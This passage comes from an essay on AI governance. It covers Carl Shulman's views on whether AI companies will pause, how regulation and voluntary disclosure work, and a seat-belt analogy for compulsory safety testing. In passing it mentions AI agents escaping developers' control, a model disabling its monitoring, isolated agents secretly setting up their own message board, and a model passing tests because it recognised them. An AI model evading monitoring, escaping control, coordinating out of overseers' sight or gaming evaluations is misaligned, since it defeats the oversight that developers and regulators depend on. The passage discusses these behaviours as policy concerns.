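Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, had made a similar prediction about companies in a comment on Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace's essay urged people who feared disaster to consider slowing AI down instead of only trying to make it safe. Shulman replied that most AI companies and their employees hardly believed in the risk and spent almost nothing on reducing it. A company that won't spend a small part of its profits on safety is unlikely to give up the profits altogether, but it might pay for research that could demonstrate a problem, or let others test its models. Convincing results could then win support for stronger measures, including an industry-wide slowdown.

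Events since then fit his prediction fairly well. New York kept its reporting requirements but dropped its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The White House Accord includes monitoring and auditors, but no promise to pause. Even Anthropic, which takes the risk seriously, dropped its pledge to pause the same year it promised to let evaluators work inside the company.

His plan works only if the tests can reveal a problem and sceptics accept the results. An ambiguous result like the log of the agent's escape wouldn't persuade the dismissive chief executive. A clearer demonstration, such as a model repeatedly disabling its monitoring in several sandboxes, might.

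Shulman also had doubts about alliances. He expected campaigners who cared about privacy or discrimination, and thought AI takeover was nonsense, to press for privacy rules rather than limits on computing power. Another commenter replied that digital rights campaigners had already influenced research on making AI systems fair and explainable. People who work on cybersecurity are more natural allies than campaigners on privacy or discrimination, because a model will often have to break into a computer to escape its developer's control.

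In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman didn't support companies pausing voluntarily, but saw a stronger case for binding international controls as the most dangerous period approached. Such controls would require persuading several governments at once. They would probably have to be persuaded that misalignment itself is a danger, because a government that feared only hackers might prefer to build the strongest model first and use it for defence.

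### What only a convinced developer does

A legislature can't name a danger that nobody has found yet. Few checklists would have included a test for whether a thousand supposedly isolated agents might set up their own message board, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. A law can require companies to search for unlisted risks, as Europe's Code does, but officials would struggle to check how hard the companies looked. A developer will let curious engineers spend a month on a strange result if it thinks there is something to find, but will otherwise want them back on the product.

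Developers' beliefs about misalignment also matter when the evidence is ambiguous. A regulator can approve a list of results that will trigger retraining, but the list can only cover events that somebody has imagined. When something new appears in a log, the developer is usually the first to see it and has to decide whether to investigate.

Outsiders hear bad news sooner if a company volunteers it. Australia's committee wants to encourage this by stopping regulators from basing penalties on certain information that companies have to report. That protection could persuade a chief executive who dismisses misalignment but fears fines to report an event, although he would first have to recognise it as worth reporting. Companies that take misalignment seriously may also disclose late, as OpenAI did when it notified Australia.

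A developer convinced of the risk of misalignment may stop before any rule requires it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although no law forbade its release. Regulators can order a halt only after they learn of the problem and gather the evidence the law requires. By then, the company may have been using the model internally for months.

A head of safety who takes misalignment seriously could do much of this even if the chief executive doesn't, given money to investigate and authority to delay a release. But a dismissive chief executive chooses who gets that job. Shulman thought that even at the companies making more effort on safety, the people with the most power strongly favoured racing ahead.

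### Can compulsion change minds?

People sometimes come to accept a precaution after a law forces them to take it. Before Britain made front seat belts compulsory in January 1983, years of advertising had persuaded only about 40% of front-seat occupants to wear them. The figure rose above 90% almost as soon as the law took effect. In the United States, belt use rose from about 14% in 1983, the year before New York passed the first state law requiring belts, to about 91% in 2024. The British rise is better evidence of a law's effect, because the American one took decades and cars gained warning chimes in that time.

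Opinions can change too. Sweden required front-seat belts from 1975, and Fhanér and Hane's *Seat belts: Opinion effects of law-induced use* (1979) found that people who began wearing them because of the law came to see them more favourably. New Hampshire has never required adults to wear belts, yet roughly three-quarters of people there do. Laws in the surrounding states may have helped make wearing them normal.

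The comparison with seat belts works best for simple, repeated precautions. An engineer who has to check a sandbox's settings before every test may soon do it without thinking. The check works whether or not she believes the agent would try to escape, just as a seat belt protects a driver who doubts she needs it. A search for hidden misalignment is different because its value depends on how hard the searcher tries. Unlike an unfastened belt, which a police officer can see through the car window, a lack of effort may not be visible to an inspector.

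Compulsory safety tests are harder to get used to than seat belts because they delay every major release by ten weeks. Drivers also know that crashes happen, whereas a developer's staff may doubt that misalignment is a real danger. If the tests keep coming back clean, the requirement could strengthen that doubt, even if the model passed only because it recognised the tests.

Requiring safety practices might change a company through hiring. A developer that must test for loss of control every year needs people to do it, and many of those who apply will think the work matters. They will write the reports, talk to the regulator and train the next recruits. After several years, the company could have a whole department of people who believe the danger is real, even if the chief executive still doesn't.
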